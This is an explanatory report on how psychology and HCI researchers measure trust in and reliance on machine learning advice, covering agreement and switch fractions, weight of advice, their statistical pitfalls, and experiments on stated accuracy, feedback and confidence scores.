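# Measuring trust in machine learning models by behaviour: how often people agree with a model and switch to its answer

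## What is the difference between trusting a model and relying on it?

A machine learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from patterns in past data. Doctors, lenders, judges and chatbot users now make decisions with a model's output in front of them, and researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction want to know how far they trust it. Because trust is hard to observe, many researchers count how often a person's final answer matches the model's (agreement) and how often a person drops their own answer for the model's (switching). Whether these counts also measure trust depends on how one defines it.

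### A typical trial

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, paid 1,994 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to predict the outcomes of speed dates. Each subject first read a real speed dater's age, field of study, what the dater valued in a partner, and how the dater had scored the other person on traits such as attractiveness and sincerity. The subject predicted whether the dater would want a second meeting, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could keep or revise the first answer. Each subject did this forty times. The daters had recorded whether they wanted a second meeting, so the researchers knew which predictions were right.

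The model's prediction is the advice. The subject's prediction before seeing the advice is the initial answer, and their prediction after seeing it is the final answer. If the subject predicts yes, the model predicts no, and the subject changes to no, the change is called a switch. If the subject had predicted no from the start, the final answer would also match the advice, but there would be no switch.

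In a two-step experiment, people answer, see the model's advice and may then revise their answer. In a one-step experiment, the advice is on the screen from the beginning, and the researcher records only a final answer. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) traces the two-step design to the "judge-advisor system" of older research on human advice, in which one person makes an estimate, hears an advisor and then decides. Of 71 experimental papers in the survey, 36 used two steps and 35 used one. With one step, researchers can't tell whether a person who agrees with the model used its advice or would have given that answer anyway. The second step removes much of that doubt, but few real products make people answer first, since most software simply shows its output and lets the user decide whether to use it.

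*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-step design to conversation. Students answered thirty reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again. The chatbot gave its advice as an argument that students could question, whereas Yin and colleagues' subjects saw only a yes or no.

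### An attitude and a behaviour

The clicks in such a trial do not show what the subject thinks of the model. Much of this research uses the definition of trust that Lee and See proposed in *Trust in Automation* in 2004, when the machines studied were mostly autopilots and factory controllers. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust therefore requires that the outcome be uncertain and that it could harm the person. The speed-dating trial barely meets the second condition. Some subjects earned ten cents for each correct final prediction, while others received a flat $1.50 and lost nothing by being wrong.

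Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever the reason. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain borrowed from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A subject hears that the model was right on 90 percent of earlier dates (a belief), comes to expect help from it (trust), decides to go along with it when in doubt (an intention), and follows its answer by clicking "no" (reliance). Workload, confidence in one's own ability, and the operator's grasp of the situation also affect the chain. Lee and See therefore conclude, in an often-repeated phrase, that trust guides reliance but "does not completely determine" it.

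It is easy to find cases where people rely on a model without trusting it. Eckhardt and colleagues imagine a judge who has had a bad experience with COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and therefore distrusts it. The judge may still base a sentence on the score because there is no alternative, or to share responsibility for the decision.

Some employees have even less choice. A news report in the AI Incident Database, drawing on documents obtained by the news outlet Stat, describes case managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. An algorithm projected how many days each patient would spend in a nursing home. The company told the managers to keep stays within 3 percent of the projection in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023, or face discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use the algorithm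 to decide coverage, and called a lawsuit over the matter meritless. If the documents are accurate, the managers' decisions must have matched the projections very closely, and that match would not show whether any of them trusted the algorithm.

Trust without reliance is just as common. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system and intend to use it but don't, because they have no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A driver may trust a navigation app completely but leave it off on the way home because the route is familiar.

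*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found both mismatches in interviews and think-aloud sessions with students. The students credited human instructors with more knowledge than AI systems, yet turned to the AI more. Social barriers kept them from asking the people they trusted. The authors conclude that raising students' trust in their instructors would not lead them to ask more questions while those barriers remained.

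### Stated trust and demonstrated trust

If trust is an attitude, the obvious way to measure it is to ask people about it. At the end of their experiment, Yin and colleagues had subjects rate their trust in the model from one ("I didn't trust it at all") to ten ("I fully trust it"). Other researchers use longer questionnaires, most often a twelve-item checklist that Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published in 2000, with items on deceit, reliability and integrity. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) calls what these instruments measure "perceived trust", which could more plainly be called self-reported trust. Miller contrasts it with "demonstrated trust", which a person shows by relying on a machine when they could have done otherwise.

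Demonstrated trust is an appealing measure because people can choose nine on a ten-point trust scale without committing to anything. Economists studying trust between people had the same problem, and one of their solutions was the investment game, in which players hand over real money and depend on one another for the return. Miller points out that self-reports in experiments can be inaccurate, and cites earlier work in which people's trust ratings did not match their actions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) add in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* that people tend to overestimate how well they understand a device, so when a model explains its predictions, a high rating may show only that the explanation felt clear. They recommend instead using the two-step design and counting how often people change their minds when the model disagrees with them.

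Miller counts behaviour as a demonstration of trust only under certain conditions. The task must have an outcome that researchers can score. Participants must know that they stand to lose something by trusting wrongly. They must also have a real choice about whether to rely on the machine, which the naviHealth managers clearly did not have.

For such a test, Miller builds on other researchers' "trust fall game", named after the exercise in which a person falls backwards and hopes that colleagues will catch them. Participants first watch or use a machine, then choose for each new problem whether to hand it to the machine or solve it themselves. In the versions Miller recommends, they choose without seeing the machine's answer, so they can rely only on their opinions of the machine and of themselves. In the speed-dating trial, by contrast, the subject sees the advice and can compare it with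 the dater's profile. A subject there might switch because the model's "no" drew their attention to a low score they had overlooked.

Miller still wants ratings to be used alongside measures of behaviour. An explanation would be poorly designed if it made people rely on a system more while they still felt they did not trust it, and only a questionnaire or an interview would reveal that problem.

### The narrower meaning of "reliance"

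Engineers and psychologists who study alarms use the word "reliance" more narrowly. Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back from action while it stays silent. A household complies with a smoke detector by leaving the building when it goes off, and relies on it by sleeping through the night when it does not.

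The distinction matters because how readily people should comply depends on how often an alarm means real danger, while how readily they should relax depends on how often silence means safety. In practice, people do not fully separate the two. In 2012 Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked sixty students to search blurred grids of digits for a 3, with a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat" before each image. They measured how far each cue shifted the students' readiness to report a threat, compared with blocks that had no cues. In one pair of groups, the green cue was right 90 percent of the time throughout, and only the accuracy of the red cue differed. Where red was right 95 percent of the time, students became less ready to report a threat when they saw green. Where red was right 75 percent of the time, the green cue had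 no detectable effect. A less accurate green cue did not measurably change responses to red, but with about fifteen students in a group, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, keeps the alarm researchers' meanings and uses "dependence" as a wider term for both responses. Most work on machine learning uses "reliance" for the wider idea, as this report does from here on. In this sense, a subject relies on the model whether they follow its "no" or its "yes".

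### Does following advice measure trust?

Researchers disagree about what to call the behaviour they count. Spillner and colleagues say that people who change their answer when the AI disagrees show that they trust it enough to put its recommendation above their own first opinion. Yin and colleagues measure trust partly by how often subjects revise their predictions to match the model's. Jones and colleagues use "trust" and "reliance" more or less interchangeably for following a chatbot. The terms have also varied in research on alarms. In 2001 Meyer presented compliance and reliance as two dimensions of users' trust, but three years later, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, described them as two forms of response.

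Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argue that researchers should measure both trust and reliance, using "trust" for what scales measure and "reliance" for what people do. (XAI is explainable AI, research on making a model's decisions understandable to people.) They compare two experiments that were both meant to measure trust. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan defined trust as the share of cases in which people relied on the machine's prediction, and found that showing explanations raised it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues used a survey scale, and found that explaining an algorithm did not change trust. The two teams measured different things, so their results do not necessarily contradict each other. Scharowski and colleagues suspect that this difference in measurement is one reason why the evidence on transparency and trust is so mixed. They argue that trust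 is an attitude, which cannot be observed directly and makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. Researchers who use only questionnaires may therefore wrongly assume that people will use a system they rate highly, while those who measure only behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust whatever they use.

Some philosophers go further and say that trust in a machine is a category mistake. They argue that trusting someone means being open to betrayal, and a machine cannot betray anyone, so researchers can measure only reliance.

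There is a better argument than convenience for treating reliance as a sign of trust. A widely used definition by Roger Mayer and colleagues makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. Miller builds on it, arguing that trust requires accepting risk, and that a person accepts no risk without some reliance on the machine. On that view, freely choosing to rely on a model with something at stake comes close to being trust in action, and a high rating from someone who never acts on it looks like weaker evidence. But this reasoning can go too far. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small pilot study of chatbots that gave cybersecurity advice, describes a case of someone doubting the advice and following it anyway, and suggests that this may reveal a "latent trust". If following advice shows trust even when the person says they distrust it,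 then no instance of following advice could count against the view that reliance shows trust.

Much of the disagreement is over definitions. The behavioural measure is still useful under Lee and See's definition, which treats reliance as an effect of trust that also has other causes, because an experimenter can try to hold those other causes constant. Yin and colleagues randomly assigned subjects to be told that the model had been right either 60 or 95 percent of the time, and showed everyone the same dates and predictions. If the 95 percent group switches more, the natural explanation is that they expected more of the model. Such a claim about a difference between groups is much safer than treating one person's switches as an amount of trust, but readers often cannot tell which kind of claim an experiment is meant to support. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, in *How to Evaluate Trust in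 AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, surveyed the methods in use and found that researchers commonly leave the definition of trust out of their experimental protocols.

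## How are agreement and switching calculated?

Yin and colleagues defined both measures in a way that many later researchers have used. The agreement fraction is the number of tasks on which a person's final answer matches the model's, divided by the total number of tasks. The switch fraction is the number of tasks on which the person first disagreed with the model and then changed to its answer, divided by the number of tasks on which they first disagreed.

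In symbols, let N be the number of tasks, M the number of final answers that match the advice, D the number of initial disagreements and W the number of switches. Then:

Agreement fraction: A = M / N

Switch fraction: S = W / D

Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions in a two-step experiment. Her initial answer matches the model's on 59 questions, and she keeps all 59 answers. After seeing the model's advice on the other 41, she changes to its answer on 26 and keeps her own on 15. Her final answers match the model's on 59 + 26 = 85 questions, so her agreement fraction is 85%. Her switch fraction is 26 / 41, or about 63%.

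Ben also answers 100 questions. His initial answer matches the model's on 88 of them, perhaps because both are good at the task. He keeps his own answer on the other 12.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agreements, all kept | 59 | 88 |
| Initial disagreements | 41 | 12 |
| Switches | 26 | 0 |
| Agreement fraction | 85% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | 63% | 0% |

Ben agrees with the model more often than Ana does, but he would have given the same 100 answers without seeing it. The switch fraction therefore excludes tasks on which the person's first answer already matches the model's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that nobody can infer reliance from such tasks.

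### How the two fractions are linked

A final answer can match the advice in two ways. Either the person agreed at the start and kept that answer, or the person disagreed at the start and switched. Write d for the share of tasks with an initial disagreement (D / N), so that 1 − d is the share with an initial agreement. Write k for the share of initial agreements that the person keeps. Kept agreements then make up (1 − d)k of all tasks, and switches make up dS. Adding them gives:

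A = (1 − d)k + dS

For Ana this is 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.63 ≈ 0.85. For Ben it is 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.88.

k is nearly always close to 1, because people rarely change an answer that matches the model's. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) reports such changes in 6 of 375 cases, which puts k at about 0.98, and excludes those six cases from the rest of its analysis. Some experiments don't allow such changes. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. When the model's prediction was shown and matched the participant's own, the software recorded it as final without asking again, so k was exactly 1.

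If k is 1, the equation simplifies to A = 1 − d(1 − S). The person's final answer then differs from the model's only on tasks where they disagreed at first and did not switch, which for Ana are 15 tasks in 100. Agreement also cannot fall below 1 − d, so Ana would have agreed with the model 59% of the time even if she had ignored it completely.

In the simplified equation, when the switch fraction rises, agreement rises by only d times as much. If Ana's switch fraction rose by 10 points, her agreement would rise by about 4. Ben had 12 disagreements, so the same rise would add about 1 point to his agreement. If participants mostly agree with the model from the start, an experimenter could therefore change their switching a good deal and see almost no change in agreement.

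Readers can also rearrange the equation to estimate how often people initially disagreed, since d = (1 − A) / (1 − S) when k is 1. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AI systems at once, reports an average agreement of 0.91 and an average switch fraction of 0.56 for one set of tasks on which all the systems gave the same answer. These averages imply that people initially disagreed with the systems on about a fifth of the tasks. The estimate is rough because the averages were taken over different people.

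The value of d depends partly on which tasks the researchers pick. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of tasks from five levels of model confidence, so their participants saw more low-confidence cases than they would have in a random sample. Participants seldom disagreed with the model when it was very confident. With a random sample, the same participants would probably have agreed with the model more often, even if they had switched at the same rate.

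### One name, several definitions

Papers that report a "switch rate" or "switch percentage" do not always divide by the same thing. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, reports how often people changed to the AI's guess when their own guess differed. It gives the result as a share of "the transcripts", roughly 24% among people who knew nothing about the AI's quality. On its own, that phrase could mean all transcripts or only those with a disagreement. Ana's 26 switches, for example, are 63% of her disagreements but only 26% of her tasks. A rate over all tasks equals d × S, so it rises when people disagree with the model more often, even if they are no more likely to switch when they disagree.

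Researchers also differ over which changes of answer to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines the switch fraction in two ways. The main text defines it as the percentage of decisions in which users "change their initial decision after seeing the AI advice". The appendix counts only changes to the system's answer and divides them by the number of initial disagreements, as Yin and colleagues do.

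For yes-or-no questions, counting every changed answer gives nearly the same result as counting only changes to the model's answer. Anyone who disagrees with the model and changes their answer must change to the model's, so the counts differ only in the rare cases where someone who agreed with the model changes their answer. With more options, the difference can be larger. A person might first choose A, see the model recommend B, and settle on C, perhaps because the advice made them reread the question. Only the first method counts this change. Ten of the 22 experiments in the review used tasks with more than two options. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* uses "switch" for changes toward or away from the model's answer, and reports six switches among people who already agreed with the model. Under Yin and colleagues' definition, that number would always be zero.

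Zhang and colleagues use "switch percentage" even more broadly, for two different measures. Some of their participants saw the model's prediction and, if it differed from their own, chose between the two. Their switch percentage is the share of disagreements in which they chose the model's answer. Other participants had to decide whether to let the model answer for them without seeing its prediction, much as in the trust fall game that Miller recommends. Their switch percentage is the share of all trials they handed over to the model. Someone who handed over 26 of 100 trials would have a switch percentage of 26%, even if the hidden prediction matched their own answer on many of those trials. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in switch percentage between the two groups. But because the percentages are shares of different totals, similar figures do not show that people were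 equally ready to rely on a model whose answer they could not see.

Zhang and colleagues also report an "agreement percentage", which matches Yin and colleagues' agreement fraction. They regard switching as the stricter measure of trust because it takes a deliberate act, and they note that Lai and Tan used agreement. So the "trust" that explanations raised in Lai and Tan's experiment was agreement with the machine, a measure that also includes people like Ben.

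Two researchers using identical definitions can get different group results from the same data, depending on how they average. Yin and colleagues calculated a score for each subject, separately for the first and last twenty tasks, and then averaged the scores within each group. This method gives Ana and Ben an average switch fraction of (63% + 0%) / 2, or 32%. Pooling Ana's and Ben's disagreements instead gives 26 switches out of 53, or 49%. The pooled figure gives more weight to people who disagree with the model often. It is the share of all disagreements that end in a switch, while the average of individual scores describes the typical person.

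### Numerical answers

If the task is to estimate a house price or a patient's length of stay, people can move part of the way towards the model's answer, and counting exact matches would miss most of its influence. Psychologists who study human advice use a measure called weight of advice, which Scharowski and colleagues recommend as a measure of reliance on AI:

Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

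*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives a simple example. A person guesses that the flight from Paris to Amsterdam covers 400 km, receives the advice "500 km", and revises the guess to 450 km. The revision covers 50 of the 100 km between the guess and the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if the person ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it in full.

The switch fraction is a special case of the weight of advice. On a yes-or-no task, with "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1, the weight of advice is 1 if a person who first disagrees with the model switches to its answer, and 0 if not. Its average over all initial disagreements is therefore the switch fraction.

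*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when they had reason to think the advisor was poor, 37% when the advisor's quality was unspecified and 48% when they had reason to think the advisor was good.

The formula runs into trouble when an answer falls outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice. Some researchers keep the plus and minus signs, as above, while others use absolute values, which record only the size of each difference. With an initial answer of 400 km and advice of 500 km, the two versions give:

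| Final answer | With signs | With absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| 400 km (ignores the advice) | 0 | 0 |
| 450 km (goes halfway) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 500 km (adopts the advice) | 1 | 1 |
| 520 km (overshoots) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 380 km (moves away) | −0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row is worrying because, when absolute values are used, a person who moves away from the advice gets the same score as one who moves a fifth of the way towards it.

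Papers differ in how they handle scores below 0 or above 1. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* moves these scores, 2.67% of its total, to the nearer limit. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* deletes them, about 3% of its total. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* excludes only scores above 2 or below −1, although its formula uses absolute values and so can't produce a negative score. Raees and Papangelis print the formula inverted, with the person's movement in the denominator. The Paris–Amsterdam guess would then score 2 instead of 0.5, and a person who ignored the advice would have no score.

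When the advice equals the initial answer, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. *Belief Revision and Delusions* explains that this can't be fixed, because a person who keeps the first answer and a person who adopts the advice give the same final answer. Researchers normally drop these cases, which are usually few but not a random selection. In the *Vigilant conservatism* experiment, the advice on ordinary questions was the correct answer, so the 16 trials dropped for this reason were those where the participant's initial answer was correct.

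Advice that is merely close to the initial answer causes a different problem, since dividing by a small gap can produce a huge ratio. If the guess is 400 km, the advice 402 and the final answer 410, the weight of advice is 5. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 participants played a city manager making forecasts, with advice labelled as coming from an organisation's own AI ("enterprise AI"), a personal AI assistant or a human expert. To test how much small gaps matter, Liu and Sinchaisri recalculated the average weight of advice with different minimum gaps between forecast and advice, and with and without cutting scores off at 0 and 1. For enterprise AI the result was always 0.38 or 0.39.

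The method of averaging made far more difference. When Liu and Sinchaisri instead fitted a single weight to all the enterprise-AI rounds by least squares, they got 0.65. That method weights each round by the square of the gap between forecast and advice, so a round with a gap of 100 counts a hundred times as much as one with a gap of 10. It also moved enterprise AI from last to first among the advisors. By average weight of advice, the human expert had the most influence (0.44) and enterprise AI the least (0.38), although the differences were not statistically significant. By fitted weight, enterprise AI had 0.65 and each of the others had 0.55. In comparisons of weight of advice between papers, the averaging method is therefore more important to check than the trimming of outliers.

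An average can also hide differences in how people use advice. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) point out that a mean of 0.3, typical in this research, could come from someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice, or from someone who ignores it on 70% of trials and adopts it completely on the rest. Jack Soll and Richard Larrick had earlier plotted individual scores and found peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1, which suggests a mixture of strategies. Love and colleagues therefore recommend examining the whole distribution of scores. They also see a weakness in yes-or-no tasks, which don't distinguish a person who trusts the model just enough to switch from one who trusts it completely.

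### How precise is a switch fraction?

The switch fraction is calculated only from tasks where the person and the model disagree, so it is often much less precise than the total number of tasks suggests. For one person, its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is usually calculated as the square root of S(1 − S) / D, where S is the switch fraction and D is the number of disagreements. Someone who switches on 6 of 12 disagreements has a switch fraction of 50% and a standard error of about 14 percentage points. This gives a rough 95% range of 22% to 78%, so the person might seldom follow the model or usually follow it. Halving the standard error would take four times as many disagreements.

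Ana's 63% comes from 41 disagreements and has a standard error of about 7.5 points. In a phase of twenty tasks, like those in the speed-dating experiment, she would disagree with the model about eight times, and the standard error would be about 17 points. Ben's score of zero is also uncertain, although the formula wrongly gives it a standard error of zero. A person who switches one time in five would still have about a 7% chance of never switching in 12 disagreements.

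People who never disagree with the model have no switch fraction, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. Their agreement fraction is usually 100%. If Ben did only twenty tasks and had the same 12% chance of disagreeing on each, he would have about an 8% chance of having no switch fraction. A researcher who drops these people from the switching analysis but keeps them in the agreement analysis is comparing two slightly different groups, because the switching analysis leaves out the people whose answers were closest to the model's.

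Large samples reduce these errors, but by less than the number of trials suggests. Suppose 50 people each disagree with the model 12 times, giving 600 decisions to switch or stay. If the decisions were independent, the standard error of a 50% switch fraction would be about 2 percentage points. But some people switch readily and others hardly ever do, so we learn less about people in general from ten decisions by one person than from one decision each by ten people. In *More Isn't Always Better*, the switch fraction averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.34 between people, compared with 0.12 for agreement. Part of that spread is chance, because each person's score is based on few disagreements, but part probably reflects real differences between people. If the correlation between two decisions by the same person were 0.3, the 600 decisions would provide about as much information as 140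 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 4 points.

Feedback can also make a person's trials depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues told participants after every trial whether they and the model had been right, so an early mistake by the model could affect many later choices. Yin and colleagues gave feedback only once, after the first twenty tasks.

When each participant completes many trials, treating every trial as an independent observation usually makes a paper's results look more certain than they are. There are several good ways to avoid this. Yin and colleagues reduced each subject's trials to one score per phase before comparing groups, so that each subject counted once. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* analysed individual trials with a statistical model that includes a separate term for each participant. Liu and Sinchaisri estimated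 uncertainty by resampling their data 20,000 times, each time drawing whole participants with all their rounds.

### What one-step designs leave out

Researchers who use a one-step design can calculate the agreement fraction but not the switch fraction, because they don't collect the initial answers needed to count disagreements with the model.

Suppose a one-step experiment finds 85% agreement, and assume that people would have kept every initial agreement. The equation then allows any switch fraction from 0 to 85%, depending on how often people would have initially disagreed with the model. If they would have disagreed on 15% of tasks, they followed the model on none of those. If they would have disagreed on 41%, they followed it on 63% of those, like Ana. If they would have disagreed on every task, they followed it on 85%.

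In their April 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis counted how often researchers used each measure across 22 experiments. Eight experiments used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction, often together, although the paper's appendix lists only seven for switching. Sixteen measured the accuracy of the final decision, and one used weight of advice. Twenty experiments used a two-step design and four used a one-step design, including two that used both.

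These counts come from Raees and Papangelis, who selected studies of appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow the model when that is the better choice and not otherwise. They excluded experiments that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy, so the two fractions are probably more common in research on AI advice generally than eight in 22. Their selection also favours two-step designs, because several measures of appropriate reliance need an initial answer. In the broader survey by Eckhardt and colleagues, one-step designs were about as common as two-step ones.

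## What makes agreement and switching rise or fall in experiments?

Most experimenters who study agreement and switching vary how good the model appears to be and measure whether people follow it more or less. *Do I Trust a Machine?* (Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 2018), an Australian study, did this with a single count before Yin and colleagues defined the agreement and switch fractions in 2019. Its 22 participants inspected drinking glasses in a simulated factory, where a warning light came on when a monitoring system judged a glass faulty. They chose to pass or examine each glass, and the screen then showed its true condition. Each participant judged thirty glasses with each of four systems, which were right 100, 90, 80 and 70% of the time, and rated their trust in the system after every glass.

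Yu and colleagues called the ratings "explicit trust" and the share of decisions that matched the system's suggestion "implicit trust". The second measure is the agreement fraction in a one-step design. By the end, the average rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) had reached 1 for the perfect system and had fallen as low as 0.33 for the worst. Agreement changed much less and stayed above 0.9 for all four systems. Only the 70% system ended with significantly less agreement than the perfect one, and they concluded that people stop accepting a system somewhere between 70 and 80% accuracy. With only four levels of accuracy and 21 people in the analysis, a gradual decline could have produced much the same results.

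Participants had little reason to disagree with the system, because they did not see the glass before deciding. Anyone who overrode even the worst system would have been right only 30% of the time. People have more reason to disagree on tasks where they can form their own opinion.

### Stating how accurate a model is

In their first experiment, which used a speed dating task, Yin and colleagues divided 1,994 subjects into five groups. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The other four each read a different figure for how often it had been right on a large set of speed daters (60, 70, 90 or 95%), and saw a reminder beside every prediction. Within each group, some subjects earned a bonus for correct answers and others did not, which made ten groups in all. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data for this experiment and for each of the next two.

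All ten groups saw the same forty dates and the same forty predictions. If the 95% group had seen a better model, its predictions might have matched the subjects' own first answers more often, and agreement would have risen even among people who ignored the stated accuracy. Because the predictions were identical, any difference between the groups must come from the stated accuracy or from chance. To do this without lying to anyone, Yin and colleagues built four models that scored 60, 70, 90 and 95% on 500 daters kept out of training, and used forty dates on which all four gave the same answer.

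Over the first twenty dates, subjects agreed with the model and switched to its answer more often when its stated accuracy was high. Differences between the average scores of groups shown different stated accuracies made up 3.6% of the total variation in agreement and 6.1% of the total variation in switching (eta squared of 0.036 and 0.061).

These shares look small partly because one person's switch fraction is imprecise after only twenty tasks, so much of the remaining variation is chance. If stated accuracy made no difference, the probability of group differences this large would be less than one in a trillion for either measure.

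Nearly all the significant differences were between subjects who had read that the model was 90 or 95% accurate and everyone else. Those who read 60 or 70% followed the model about as often as those given no figure, which suggests that people already expected middling accuracy.

Offering a bonus made no detectable difference to agreement or switching. Subjects who could earn up to $4 extra agreed and switched about as often as the rest (p = 0.30 and p = 0.11 over the first twenty dates). Yin and colleagues warn that larger stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decision, might still matter.

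After twenty dates, every subject saw a feedback screen with their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. On the remaining twenty dates, eta squared for stated accuracy fell to 0.007 for agreement and 0.014 for switching, though both effects were still statistically significant. Eta squared is based on squared differences, so a fall to about a quarter of its earlier value means the gaps between groups roughly halved relative to the spread between people.

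### Why switching responded more than agreement

Eta squared was larger for switching than for agreement, both before and after feedback. Agreement A is related to the switch fraction S by A = 1 − d(1 − S), where d is the share of tasks with an initial disagreement. Agreement therefore rises by only d times as much as S, which partly explains the difference.

That can't be the whole explanation, because eta squared does not depend on the scale of a measure. If everyone disagreed on exactly 40% of tasks, the gaps between groups and the differences between people in the same group would both shrink to 40% of their size, so eta squared would be the same for both measures.

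The rest of the explanation is that people differ in how often they initially disagree. Suppose two equally large groups have switch fractions that differ by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of 30 points within each group:

| | Gap between groups | Spread within groups | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 20 points | 30 points | 0.10 |
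| Agreement, if everyone disagrees on 40% of tasks | 8 points | 12 points | 0.10 |
| Agreement, if disagreement varies between people | 8 points | 15 points | 0.07 |

In the last row, the rate of initial disagreement has a standard deviation of 15 points. If people switch on 40% of disagreements on average, this adds about 9 points of spread to agreement (0.6 × 15). Independent spreads combine as squares, so spreads of 12 and 9 points give a total of 15 (12² + 9² = 15²). Subjects give their initial answers before seeing the prediction, so the stated accuracy cannot explain any of this extra spread, and eta squared falls.

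Switching also has a weakness, since each person's score comes from only a few disagreements. That evidently mattered less in this experiment, because when Yin and colleagues compared the groups two at a time after feedback, they found five significant differences in switching and none in agreement. A researcher who had recorded only agreement might have missed which groups differed.

### Seeing how accurate a model is

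After the feedback screen, subjects in all ten groups agreed with the model more often. They also switched to its answer more often, and that increase was significant in seven groups. Both measures rose even among people who had read that the model was 95% accurate and had just learned that it had been right only 80% of the time. If they had been comparing the model with its advertised accuracy, they should have followed it less.

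Yin and colleagues think subjects compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 had done as well as the model on the first twenty dates. To test this, the researchers looked at 176 subjects who had scored higher than the model's stated accuracy but lower than the 80% it achieved. These subjects might have followed the model less if they were comparing their own score with the stated figure. Instead, their switch fractions rose by 11 to 23 points across groups, though the rise was not significant in two groups with only 14 and 16 people. The researchers had not planned this analysis. Every subject also saw the feedback screen, so we can't tell how much switching would have risen without it, through practice or fatigue.

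The second experiment, with 757 subjects, tested whether stated accuracy would still matter after subjects learned that the model had done very badly or very well. Subjects read that the model was 60% or 90% accurate, then learned that it had been right on either 55% or 100% of the first twenty dates. Before this feedback, the higher stated accuracy increased both agreement and switching in both feedback groups. The effect persisted after feedback in the 100% group, but the researchers could no longer detect it in the 55% group (p = 0.51 for agreement and 0.52 for switching).

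In the third experiment, 1,042 subjects read that the model was 50 or 90% accurate and then saw it score 55, 80 or 100%. This time everyone saw the same predictions on the last twenty dates, so Yin and colleagues could compare the effects of different records directly. Subjects followed the model more after a better record, whatever its stated accuracy. The evidence was again stronger for switching (p < 10⁻⁸) than for agreement (p = 0.032 and 0.005 for the two stated figures). Stated accuracy still mattered after feedback, even among subjects who had seen the model score 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the second experiment missed this effect because the gap between 60 and 90% was too narrow for its sample to reveal a small difference.

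One group in the second experiment did not fit the idea that people compare the model with themselves. These subjects read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55%, and had done even worse themselves, but they did not follow it significantly more afterwards. Their disappointment at the gap between the stated and observed accuracy may have cancelled the effect of being outperformed. This result also makes practice a less likely explanation for the rises elsewhere.

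Twenty predictions are too few to measure a model's accuracy precisely. A model that gets 16 out of 20 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 58 to 92%, so one advertised as 90% accurate could easily have scored 80% by bad luck. Subjects who gave more weight to one feedback screen than to a test on a large data set may have overreacted. But a model can also do worse in use than in testing, and people who watch its results may notice before anyone updates the advertised figure.

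### Showing the model's confidence

A stated accuracy describes a model's performance across many cases. Many models can also give a confidence score, an estimate of the probability that a particular answer is right. In principle, people can use these scores to decide when to follow the model, as well as how often.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in their income-prediction experiment with 72 people. Half of them saw confidence scores, stated as how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. Half saw the model's prediction, while the other half could delegate to the model without seeing its prediction. Half were told that the model lacked one fact they had, the marital status of the person whose income was being predicted. Combining these three conditions gave eight groups of nine people.

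Participants who saw the model's confidence scores switched more often overall (p = 0.035), mainly on cases where its confidence was above 80%. On cases below 60%, they seemed to follow the model slightly less than people who saw no scores. Without scores, people followed the model at about the same rate whether it was confident or not. The scores had a similar effect on people who delegated the decision without seeing the model's answer. Learning that the model lacked information made no detectable difference, but with so few people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

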